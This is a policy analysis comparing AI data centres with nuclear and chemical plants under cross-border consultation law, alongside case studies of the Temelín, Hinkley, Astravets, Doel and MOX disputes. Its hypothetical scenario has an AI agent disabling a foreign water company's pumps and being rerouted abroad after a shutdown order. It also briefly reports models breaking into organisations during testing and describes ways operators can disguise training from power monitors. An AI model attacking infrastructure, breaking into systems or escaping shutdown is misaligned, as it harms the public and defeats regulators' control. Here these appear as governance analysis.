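| Fixed source | Yes, for decades | The building is fixed, but copies of a model can be anywhere |
| Identifiable neighbours | Yes, mainly the countries that fallout could reach | Yes for water and power, but a service can harm people in any country |
| Visible from outside | Yes | The building is visible, but the work its chips are doing is not |
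| Ease of moving the activity | Nobody moves a reactor, and replacing one takes years | Hard for the building or a very large training run, easy for a service |
| Time from failure to harm abroad | Usually hours or days, depending on the wind | Possibly seconds, if the harm travels over a network |
| Number of operators | One licence holder per plant | A few companies own most of the chips, but they have a great many customers |

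An AI data centre only partly resembles a hazardous plant because it combines three hazards: the building's effects on its surroundings, the training of new models, and the services that run on finished ones. Rules written for nuclear plants work well for the building, partly for training, and badly for services.

### Water, power and air around the building

A data centre's use of water and power, and the fumes from its generators, mostly affect people nearby, as with any large factory. The grid can carry some effects much farther. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), many of a site's chips can fall idle at intervals during training, and the site's power use then drops within seconds from almost full load to a quarter or a fifth of that, and recovers just as quickly. At a site drawing 1,000 megawatts, that would be a drop of 750 to 800 megawatts. Grid operators must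 constantly balance supply and demand, so if two countries share a grid, both have to cope with the swing.

The rules for hazardous plants can deal with all this after small changes, such as a size above which every data centre needs an assessment of its cross-border effects. The 2001 articles cover only physical harm, but that is no obstacle here. The timing is tight, however. According to *AI data centers*, a tracking page run by the research group Epoch AI, companies can turn empty land into a working site in under two years. A six-month consultation fits into that period only if it begins before construction starts.

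### Training at giant sites

Location matters for training because developers can hardly hide the amount of equipment that frontier models need. Epoch AI finds large sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists, for November 2026, about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment at the Amazon and Anthropic site in New Carlisle, Indiana, about 946 at Colossus 2 in Tennessee and about 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

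About four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The trend is clear despite this error, since the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Computing capacity is also concentrated. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. Companies also build abroad, so these shares do not show where the chips are, but capacity is geographically concentrated too. At the beginning of 2026 the United States had working capacity equal to roughly 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips and Europe had about 123,000, according to *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026).

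If rights over training went to the host state, most would go to the United States, which is already the usual home and supplier state. Abu Dhabi could also gain some, since the first phase of its campus would be about as large as the New Carlisle site. Most other governments would gain very little.

Observers cannot tell what a giant data centre is for just by seeing it, because one site can run many jobs at once. In December 2025, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete around 70 runs as large as GPT-4's in the roughly three months the original took, so one such run would occupy about a seventieth of the site. A licensing rule for giant sites might therefore cover the next frontier model but miss a copy of the 2023 frontier model, which could be trained in a much smaller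 building.

### Telling training from other work

A data centre's power use can show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, which a visit to the building cannot. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. When chips serve customers, power use has no steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

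*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The detector caught at least 96 per cent of training runs in simulated readings from a meter outside the operator's control. An operator could disguise the rhythm by constantly changing the amount of work between pauses, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also roughly doubled the computing needed to train a model, or increased it further.

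Measurements closer to the chips can also identify training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe to distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98.2 per cent using readings the chips already produce, such as temperature and power draw, without seeing any code or data. All these tests were much simpler than monitoring a working gigawatt site, and a determined operator can evade some of the methods.

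A host state could require such a meter as a condition of the grid connection, without help from the developer's home state. Its officials could then learn that a large training run was under way, but not what the model was learning to do.

### What compute providers know about their customers

The companies that rent out chips, often called compute providers, can fill in some of the rest. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what providers can observe without reading their customers' files:

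| Information | Do providers have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is, unless the details are false |
| Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer can have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether a large job is probably training or serving users |
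| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | The same, more precisely |
| The customer's code, data and model | No, by design | Which model it is and what went into it |

Billing records alone would greatly narrow the search. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the reporting threshold in a US order that the government rescinded in January 2025, would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. Very few customers rent on that scale, so a provider could check each of them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their computing from cloud companies, so these checks would cover two of the most important developers. The checks would be less useful at Google, where the provider and the developer are the same company.

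A customer could also divide a training run among several providers so that none saw the whole run. To detect this, governments would have to combine records from different companies and probably different countries. Heim and colleagues warned that developers might otherwise move their work to countries with weaker rules.

Providers are less useful for oversight once a model is in service. They can close a customer's account, but Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could not cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider's power and billing records may look much the same for a hospital's booking assistant as for an agent attacking a hospital.

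### Training spread over several countries

Rules for hazardous plants are harder to apply if a developer divides one training run among distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. When the engineers disabled whole groups of chips, training continued and the groups rejoined later. This resilience is useful to the developer but could make a run harder for a regulator to stop. If the same system ran in four countries, the run could continue even after one of them cut the power to its share.

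Much larger runs of this kind look possible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* judged it technically feasible to distribute a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would average more than 400 megawatts each, so satellites could still find them. The host states would keep their rights to license and inspect, but would need to act together to stop the run. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend that Europe prepare for such training, partly because it would spread the benefits of hosting across more countries.

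A data centre is easier to oversee than thousands of small computers training a model together over the ordinary internet. No government could find them all, and there might be no central operator to receive an order. Training frontier models this way is a distant prospect for now. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the computing used for frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The computing used in these projects was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates held, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

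### Services that can change countries

After training, a model no longer needs the giant site. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a one-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. If the developer already has a copy in another country, it only has to redirect its users. Cloud companies do this routinely to balance their load or keep running during an outage, and customers seldom notice.

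Running the largest models has usually required tightly connected chips, which limits the choice of sites. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how this is changing. Some networks already divide a single request among machines in different places, and many small installations could together match the output of a large one without attracting attention.

The harm can also appear anywhere. Tran sorts risks by how complicated they are and how quickly someone has to respond. A reactor accident is fairly simple, with a known location and effects that unfold over a long time. A financial crash is complicated and calls for several governments to act at once, and an AI-assisted attack on power or payment systems would be more like the crash. Smaller harms are just as hard to locate in advance. A rule about consulting the neighbours of a data centre would not have identified the Australian mayor Tran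 mentions, who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a foreign bribery scandal.

### One agent and 41 states

Suppose a Japanese company trains a model in Norway on chips that need American licences. It puts copies in data centres in Ireland, Singapore and Chile, and sells an agent in 40 countries, including all six just named but not Ghana. An agent running on the Singapore servers for a Mexican customer then disables the pumps of a water company in Ghana.

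The table shows how many states would hold each right under each position. For shared oversight, we assume that all 41 states join, appoint one lead overseer and keep their existing powers over sites, companies and markets.

| Right | Host states | Home and supplier states | Affected states | States of use | Shared oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive information before the launch | 4 | 2 | Up to 192 | 40 | 41 |
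| Be consulted before the launch | 0 | 0 | Up to 192 | 0 | 41 |
| Inspect or test something | 4 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 1, on behalf of 41 |
| License or set conditions | 4 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Stop every copy in service | 3, acting together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 alone, or 3 together |
| Hear the water company's claim | 1 (Singapore) | 1 (Japan) | 1 (Ghana) | 1 (Mexico) | 1, chosen by agreement |

The four host states are Norway, where the model was trained, and the three countries that hold copies of it. Norway's rights are of little use by the time of the accident, because closing its site would not affect the copies. Japan can order the company to withdraw the model everywhere, while the United States controls only the chips. A host might have to notify all 192 other members of the United Nations, since nobody could have known before the launch that Ghana would be the victim. All 40 states of use can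 set terms for sales in their own markets, but this does not help a country where the company makes no sales.

Now Singapore orders the data centre to shut the agent down. The company's software treats this as an ordinary outage and sends the work to Chile within moments. Fifteen minutes later the company has another copy running in India, which is also among the 40 countries.

The rights of a host state pass entirely from Singapore to Chile and India. Singapore still has the logs of the attack, but it can no longer stop the agent. Chile and India now have the power to stop it, though they may not know that anything is wrong. Ghana has to start again with two more governments. If India had to notify other states and wait up to six months for their replies, as the 2001 articles envisage, the agent could move many times before the deadline.

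Japan's position does not change, and the 40 states of use keep their powers because their customers have not moved. The United States keeps its influence unless the company switches from American-licensed chips to Chinese ones for the new servers. The joint inspectors can follow the agent to India, but not to a country outside the group.

These counts changed in 15 minutes, whereas a reactor's would stay much the same for 40 years. This is a strong reason to tie most rights over a service to the company and its customers. Singapore's power was still useful because it was the quickest way to stop the machines doing the damage. Host states could make such powers more useful by agreeing that an emergency order in one applies in all.

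### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the comparison does more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology matters politically mainly because of the bomb. Second, AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers into China, and other countries may learn to make them. Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, but the power it gets from AI increases gradually as models improve.

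These are good objections to copying the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. They are weaker objections to copying the safety rules for nuclear power stations, which do not depend on uranium being scarce. Governments also consult their neighbours about dams, even though concrete is easy to buy. The article's most relevant point for plant rules is that people can copy a trained model without limit.

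The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published a related objection, that AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries. The figures on concentration can still be right, because many firms can develop models on chips that a few companies own. A regulator who wants to monitor large training runs can start with those few companies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a more radical critic, Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing". On this view, controlling AI would require controlling computer networks in general, which is unrealistic. That may be true of AI as a whole, but a government can license a few dozen giant sites without controlling every laptop. The paper puts more weight on the risk that frontier training could become undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

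Another weakness concerns what inspectors could measure. IAEA verification works because nuclear material is physical, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an AI model's abilities have no physical equivalent. An agency that copied the IAEA without solving this problem would lack its means of verification.

Belfield replies that the critics are right about the finished model but wrong about training. Training takes enormously expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, so governments can monitor it much as they monitor uranium enrichment. If the trends he cites continue, training runs in 2030 will be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's and use 5 gigawatts. He answers the critics well on training but concedes their point on services.

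*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and defends the comparison on other grounds. It argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Several of the works study safety regulation within a single country. They recommend requiring developers, like the operators of nuclear plants, to show that their risks stay below a set level. They also recommend an expert outside regulator and compulsory reporting of accidents and near misses.

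None of these recommendations depends on where the chips are. A home state could demand proof of safety from a developer, and a state of use could demand it from anyone who sells there. The part of nuclear safety law that transfers most easily to AI may therefore help the states that the location rules leave out.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Plant-style licences for training sites will be useful if developers in 2030 still train their best models at a handful of sites that each draw more than a gigawatt. They will be much less useful if a developer trains a frontier model across many sites below 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI says are harder to find. A 5-gigawatt training run would need at least 50 such sites, so somebody would probably notice the first attempts.

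The stage of development that produces the improvements also matters. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, although using more computing power for the initial training still helps. Much of the later work is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. Separate groups of machines can produce those attempts without constant contact. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* concluded in 2025 that governments should still be able to track frontier training, but that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make this harder.

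Governments could test whether power meters reveal training runs by installing meters at a working gigawatt site and asking its engineers to hide a run. A host state that wanted the right to license training could offer one of its own sites for the test. If the engineers hid the run cheaply, the host could learn only the site's size from the meters.

The record of accidents will also help show whether a data centre resembles a hazardous plant. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during testing, before any customer was involved. If the worst incidents begin this way, at the developer's own sites, the government that can cut the power there will matter a great deal. But cutting the power will often come too late if the incidents begin with agents already on sale, because the agents will be running elsewhere by then.

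## What neighbouring states have gained from consultation rights at nuclear plants

Under the 2001 articles, a host state must consult the states at risk but may then go ahead without their agreement. Five long disputes over European nuclear sites suggest how much neighbours gain from this right. No neighbour stopped a plant from operating, but Austria obtained safety work and regular access to information. Lithuania has won repeated rulings but changed very little.

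### How the Espoo Convention works

The main treaty on consulting neighbours is the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context, which governments adopted at Espoo, Finland, in 1991. It took effect in 1997 and binds most European countries, the European Union, Canada and a few states in the Caucasus and Central Asia. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) provides its secretariat. UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017) sets out the procedure:

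1. Trigger: the project must be of a kind on the convention's list and likely to cause significant harm across a border. The list has 22 entries, including nuclear reactors, oil refineries, large dams, motorways and farms for more than 3,000 pigs. A major change to an existing plant also counts, and states can agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed.
2. Notification: the host must notify any state it thinks the project may affect as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. If that state does not reply in time, the rest of the procedure falls away.
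3. Assessment: the host sends the affected state a study of the likely effects. The study must cover reasonable alternatives, including not building at all, and must admit gaps in knowledge.
4. Public comment: people in the affected areas abroad can object, and their opportunity to do so must be equivalent to that of the host's own public.
5. Consultation: the governments discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the harm, within a period they agree on at the start.
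6. Decision: the host must take "due account" of the study, the comments and the talks, and send the affected state its decision with reasons. If important new information appears before work begins, either state can ask for talks about revising the decision.
7. Follow-up: at either state's request, the two decide whether to monitor the project's actual effects.

A host sometimes notifies no one because it sees no risk. A neighbour that disagrees can send the question to an inquiry commission of three experts. Each state appoints one expert, and those two choose the third. A host that refuses to take part can delay the inquiry but cannot block it, because UNECE's executive secretary can fill the empty seats. Filling them could take six months and the inquiry another four. The experts then give only an opinion on whether significant harm is likely.

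Romania obtained the first such opinion in 2006, about a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube delta. The experts agreed with Romania that significant harm was likely. UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023) took into account the difficulties of the war and a new agreement between Ukraine and Romania, but concluded that Ukraine was still in breach.

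The Implementation Committee is a small group of experts nominated by member states, whose members sit out cases involving the country that nominated them. It examines complaints from governments and can open a case itself if, for example, information from a campaign group gives it a "profound suspicion" of a breach. It interprets the duty to notify broadly, so a host state must notify unless it can rule out a significant effect abroad. The committee's findings go to a meeting of all member states, which can declare a breach and recommend remedies but cannot fine anyone or close a plant. A state can take another to the World Court under the convention only if both have agreed to this in advance.

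The convention also leaves in place national laws that protect industrial secrets and national security. Poland relied on this in 2023, after Belarus complained about Poland's border wall through their shared Białowieża forest. The committee asked Poland to explain its security reasons in detail. It could ask the same of a host that wanted to keep a data centre's purpose secret, but the convention gives outsiders no way to check the answer.

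### The treaty on chemical plants

UNECE's Industrial Accidents Convention, adopted in Helsinki in 1992, applies to plants that hold dangerous substances above set quantities, such as 25 tonnes of chlorine, and where an accident could harm another country. Guidance for members suggests looking at sites within 15 kilometres of a border if the danger is an explosion or a toxic cloud, and at sites much farther away if a spill could travel down a river. The treaty excludes nuclear accidents and military sites.

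The host must identify these plants, notify the countries at risk, and require operators to demonstrate that their plants are safe. Both countries prepare emergency plans and try to make them compatible. People across the border must have the same opportunities as local people to take part in decisions about prevention, but the neighbouring state has no veto here either.

The Espoo Convention mostly concerns a single decision to approve a project. The duties under the Industrial Accidents Convention last as long as the dangerous substances remain on site, which suits a hazard that can change after approval.

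### Temelín: Austria and the Czech Republic

Austrians rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and their country never opened the one plant it had built. The Czech Republic was meanwhile completing two Soviet-designed reactors at Temelín, the plant the province of Upper Austria later tried to stop in court. Many Austrians wanted Temelín closed, and their government wanted at least a proper assessment and binding safety commitments. When the first reactor started up in October 2000, protesters blocked border crossings. Vlček's thesis on Austrian press coverage of the dispute also describes Austria's attempt to veto the Czech Republic's negotiations to join the European Union.

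The two governments reached an agreement at Melk, in Austria, that December, with the European Commission's help. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected*, the Czech Republic promised to involve Austria in reviews of certain safety issues and to carry out an environmental impact assessment with Austrian input, and Austria promised to prevent further blockades. They also agreed on a hotline. In March 2001, experts from both countries and the Commission met in Prague and at the plant, where the Czech side gave presentations on five safety issues (OTS's *Expert mission in Prague and Temelin* (2001)).

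The European Commission reported that the experts had passed ten issues to regular talks between the two countries and narrowed their differences on ten major ones, which still needed review. In a second agreement, signed in Brussels in November 2001, the Czech government accepted a list of safety measures. One concerned high-pressure steam pipes that ran so close together that a break in one might damage the others.

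Austria also wanted the EU's court to be able to enforce these promises. Britain, Finland and Sweden, which had their own nuclear plants, opposed this, and Austria had to settle for a joint political declaration, as Radio Prague's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration* reports. The Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004.

Two years later, Czech authorities gave final approval to the plant, which had already been operating for nearly six years. Austria's embassy protested that it had received no official notice beforehand, and the parties in Austria's parliament called for an international lawsuit. The Czech foreign ministry rejected the protest (Archiweb's *MZV supported the approval of Temelín, rejected the Austrian protest*).

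A joint Czech-Austrian parliamentary commission on the Temelín nuclear plant ended its work in 2008, and both of the plant's reactors are still running. The Czech government's *Parliamentary commission Temelin declares its mission completed* (2008) stressed that each state may choose its own energy policy, but said both sides accepted that a neighbour has a legitimate interest in nuclear safety. Officials from the two countries still meet annually on nuclear matters, according to the Czech nuclear regulator's *List of Bilateral Cooperation with Neighbouring Countries*.

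### Hinkley Point C: Britain and its neighbours

On 19 March 2013, Britain approved two reactors at Hinkley Point, in south-west England, without notifying other countries, because it thought significant harm abroad was unlikely. A German member of parliament and Irish campaigners complained to the Espoo Convention's committee, which found that Britain had broken the convention. According to The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*, UNECE then told Britain it should consider suspending work on the site. This was only a recommendation, and work continued.

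The members were supposed to rule on the finding in Minsk in June 2017, along with cases about plants in Belarus and Ukraine. They adopted no decisions, which EUObserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) called unprecedented.

A month later, Britain offered Germany documents about the plant and 12 weeks to comment. In its letter, *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017), the British energy ministry (BEIS) still denied any breach. It said that if the comments revealed likely significant effects abroad, it would "look at how the regulatory regime might address" them. The offer came more than four years after the approval, and the ministry did not propose to reopen that decision.

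The members finally adopted decisions on Britain and Belarus in February 2019. They had to vote on these two, but adopted most of that meeting's decisions by consensus (Council of the European Union, *Espoo Convention*, 2019).

The disagreement over Britain's Hinkley nuclear plant was largely about whether a very unlikely accident counts as a likely effect. The committee of a related treaty, the Aarhus Convention on the public's environmental rights, found that Britain had not properly informed the German public about the plant's risks. It said authorities must consider how bad a nuclear accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small". Britain replied that it was confident the plant would have no significant adverse effect on any other country's environment (The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*). Governments could easily have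 the same disagreement over a frontier AI model with a small chance of causing a disaster.

In November 2025, workers at Hinkley were still installing and testing control equipment, according to ONR's inspection report *Hinkley Point C* (2026). The plant is years late because of construction problems unrelated to neighbouring states.

The complaints may have had more effect on Britain's next plant, Sizewell C. The Planning Inspectorate's *Notification in relation to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2019) informed other states about the project before the developer applied for permission. Ireland later held a nationwide consultation, and in July 2022 Britain notified the responsible Irish minister of its decision to approve the plant, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C* (2022).

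### Astravets: Lithuania and Belarus

Belarus built two Russian-designed reactors at Astravets (also spelled Ostrovets), about 40 kilometres from Lithuania's capital, Vilnius. It sent its formal notification in August 2009. According to a Lithuanian chronology published by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, the assessment arrived late and in a very poor translation, and Belarus did not arrange a proper public hearing or talks between experts.

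Lithuania took its case against Belarus to the Espoo Convention's committee in 2011. In 2013, the committee found that Belarus had chosen the site before informing Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian foreign ministry's *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*. The committee asked Belarus to answer all of Lithuania's questions and let the Lithuanian public comment. Construction began that year, and the convention's members confirmed the breach in 2014.

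Lithuania wanted the IAEA to review whether the site was suitable. Belarus invited a mission only in 2017 and excluded population density, earthquakes and geology from the mission's scope, according to a Lithuanian note in the Council of the European Union's *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties to the Convention* (2018). In 2011, Belarus also agreed to the safety checks that European countries had introduced after the Fukushima accident, but it presented its report only in October 2017. European regulators reviewed the report, found serious deficiencies and recommended improvements.

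The 2019 decision found that Belarus had not justified its choice of site. Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that the convention does not define "sufficient" information and that nobody had explained what was missing. The first objection is fair, since the convention lists what an assessment must contain but not how much detail it needs. But the lack of a definition doesn't explain why Belarus chose the site before consulting anyone.

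The first reactor started producing power in November 2020 and the second in 2023. In December 2023, the parties to the Espoo Convention unanimously reaffirmed that Belarus had breached it and noted insufficient progress (Lithuania's Ministry of the Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023)).

By March 2026, Belarus had not answered questions that Lithuania's nuclear regulator had sent ten months earlier, and Belarusian officials were talking about a third reactor. Lithuania described the situation in the Council of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026). Belarus had notified Lithuania about a planned radioactive waste store with three possible sites, and Lithuania had sent 27 comments. But media reports suggested that Belarus might already have chosen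 the site nearest Vilnius and started work. At a meeting of EU environment ministers that month, Poland, Estonia and Latvia supported Lithuania's call to suspend any expansion (Agence Europe's *European Commission closely monitoring implementation of nuclear safety recommendations at Ostrovets*).

### Doel: a court that could have stopped the reactors

Two old reactors at Doel, in Belgium, stand a few kilometres from the Dutch border. Belgian law required them to close in 2015, but parliament gave them another ten years without first assessing the environmental effects. Two Belgian environmental groups challenged the extension in the Constitutional Court. They argued that parliament should first have ordered an assessment and consulted the public and other countries, according to a presentation by Lavrysen, a judge at that court.

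The Belgian judges asked the EU's top court for guidance. In July 2019, it ruled that EU law required an assessment before the extension (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations Doel*, 2019). Belgium also had to follow the cross-border procedure because the reactors are so close to the Netherlands. But the court allowed Belgian judges to keep the extension in force temporarily if there was a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply.

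The Constitutional Court annulled the law in 2020 but gave the government until the end of 2022 to correct the procedure. Belgium carried out an assessment, consulted neighbouring countries and passed a new law. The reactors kept running throughout and closed in 2025, around the dates listed in Enerdata's *EU court allows 866 MW Doel nuclear units to continue operating*.

Belgians sued under Belgian law and forced their government to consult foreigners. No neighbour achieved as much in the other four disputes. But the judges could not undo four years of operation, and by the time they ruled, Belgium depended on the electricity.

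### The MOX Plant: Ireland and Britain

In October 2001, Britain approved a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make reactor fuel from a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides (MOX). Ireland feared radioactive pollution, accidents and attacks on ships carrying the material, so it asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend the plant's authorisation.

In December the tribunal refused because it saw no urgent need for a suspension before a full hearing. It did order the two countries to exchange information, monitor the risks to the Irish Sea and work out measures to prevent pollution. The plant started up later that month.

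Ireland also wanted to read the parts that Britain had blacked out of two consultants' reports on the plant's economic case. Another tribunal rejected this claim in 2003 because it did not regard the missing passages as environmental information under the treaty Ireland invoked. Developers could use the same argument to keep a model's business case secret, even if that case was the official reason for accepting the risk.

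The main case, Ireland's against Britain over the Sellafield nuclear plant, ended without a ruling on the plant's safety. In 2006 the EU's top court held that Ireland had broken EU law by taking a dispute with another member state to an outside tribunal, and Ireland withdrew the case the following year. Britain had already agreed in 2004, through ordinary diplomacy, to let Irish radiation experts visit Sellafield and to share data from its monitoring network.

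The plant closed in 2011 after losing its Japanese customers because of the Fukushima accident. It had a design capacity of 120 tonnes of fuel a year but made less than 20 tonnes in a decade. Ireland had been right to doubt the plant's economics, though the courts never considered them.

### What each neighbour received

| Dispute | What critics in or on behalf of neighbouring states wanted | What neighbours received | Did the plant run? |
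|---|---|---|---|
| Temelín | Closure, or safety promises that a court could enforce | Data, joint expert meetings, safety measures, a hotline and annual talks | Yes, since 2000 |
| Hinkley Point C | Notification and a say before approval | Documents and 12 weeks to comment, four years after approval | Not yet; still under construction |
| Astravets | A different site, or at least a full independent review of the chosen one | A late assessment, a partial review and several rulings in Lithuania's favour | Yes, since 2020 |
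| Doel 1 and 2 | An assessment and consultation before the extension | Both, several years late | Yes, until 2025 |
| MOX Plant | Suspension, and the economic case in full | An order to cooperate, and later visits and monitoring data | Yes, from 2001 to 2011 |

These disputes probably make consultation look worse than it is, because they became well known after something had gone wrong. If a host changes a design after a letter from a neighbour, there is no dispute to report. Governments may also choose better sites because they know they will have to justify them abroad. But the Czech operator might have made some of the changes at Temelín, the biggest success, without Austrian pressure, so consultation may have achieved less there than it seems.

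### Why Austria gained more than Lithuania

Austria had no veto over the Temelín plant, but it could block the Czech Republic's most important foreign-policy goal, joining the EU, because every member had to approve accession. In January 2002 more than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition to block accession unless Temelín closed. Austria obtained both of its main agreements while it still had that power. After the Czech Republic joined, Austria complained that it had not even received advance notice of the plant's final approval, though there may simply have been less left to concede by then.

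Lithuania tried to use electricity purchases in the same way by banning imports from Astravets. The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019) reports that officials welcomed the Espoo ruling as proof that the ban was justified. Belarus lost a natural export market, but it had built the plant with a Russian loan and could use the power at home. A boycott might have done more before construction, when Belarus could still have moved the plant.

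Public pressure worked mainly by pushing the neighbouring state's own government to act. In 2002, Irish campaigners sent Britain more than a million postcards demanding that Sellafield close, about as many as the Austrian signatures. But Ireland had no comparable decision to hold up, because Britain was already in the EU and did not need Ireland's consent for anything as valuable as membership.

The legal duty alone did little to change projects already under way, and its effect on later ones depended on the host country. Britain denied breaking the convention but notified other states early about Sizewell. In 2012, the Netherlands informed only Flemish authorities, not the national governments of Belgium and Germany, about extending the life of its Borssele plant. For a further extension beyond 2033, it consulted ten countries. Belarus now sends notifications, but Lithuania has good reason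 to doubt that it waits for replies before going ahead.

Even governments that usually respect such rules can decide that they don't apply. France's regulator extended the life of a reactor at Tricastin in June 2023 without a cross-border assessment. The Espoo committee found a breach in November 2025, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025), and the convention's members were due to consider confirming it in December 2026. The procedure can therefore take longer than building an AI data centre.

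### Whether a veto would have protected neighbours better

A veto would probably have forced Belarus to talk to Lithuania before choosing a site. Lithuania could still have consented in return for a better location, a full IAEA review and permanent access for its inspectors. A veto lets a state bargain for safety even if the host does not need its help with anything else. Countries near a dangerous plant should have that power whether or not the host wants to join the EU.

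But a government may also oppose the technology itself. Austria repeatedly told the Czechs that it objected to nuclear energy in principle, so if it had held a veto, it might have blocked Temelín however safe the plant was. The Czechs would then have needed another source of electricity, quite possibly coal, whose smoke also crosses borders.

Hostile neighbours would have vetoes too. Lithuania ran Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina, close to Belarus, until the end of 2009, and Belarus could have demanded a say over them on the same principle. If a veto had applied to everything the Espoo Convention might cover, Belarus could have tried to use it against Poland's border wall.

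Some treaties do require another state's consent. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, an exporter may not ship hazardous waste until the importing country agrees. Down To Earth's *Basel Convention advances work on e-waste, textiles, hazardous waste* (2026) reports that Switzerland calls this requirement the backbone of the convention, but that members are struggling with countries that do not answer requests. African governments asked for clearer rules on how long an exporter must wait and when silence counts as consent.

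The Basel veto works because the waste enters the territory of the state that has to agree. That is similar to a state of use refusing an AI service. Lithuania was asking for a say over what Belarus built on its own land, which is more intrusive, and it would be hard to persuade many host states to accept that.

A temporary halt imposed by a neutral panel would avoid much of this problem. With such a panel, Lithuania could have asked three independent experts to stop work at Astravets until the IAEA had examined the whole site. If the site had passed, Lithuania could not have blocked the plant just because it disliked nuclear power. The plant would have been delayed by some months, but Belarus would have kept the final decision. The panel would have to act before construction, because once a country depends on a plant, even a powerful court may leave it running, as happened at Doel.

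Belarus might have ignored the panel too, but Britain and Belgium would probably have complied, and most large data centres are in countries that care about their reputation with investors. The five disputes support giving affected states more than consultation, and a short halt of this kind would be easier to justify than a veto.

### Using the procedure for data centres

The Espoo procedure could apply to a data centre's building and surroundings with few changes. The convention's list does not include data centres, but it does include some of the things they need, such as high-voltage lines longer than 15 kilometres, very large withdrawals of groundwater, the clearing of large forests, and power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts. A gas plant that turns half its heat into electricity reaches that threshold at 150 megawatts of electrical output, far less than a one-gigawatt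 campus would need.

A campus with its own gas plant might then need a cross-border assessment, while an otherwise identical one that bought its power from the grid might not. Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on a threshold based on a site's total power use. They would probably do better to put the threshold in new agreements with their neighbours than to amend the convention. Amendments can take years to come into force and bind only the members that accept them, and neither the United States nor the UAE is a member.

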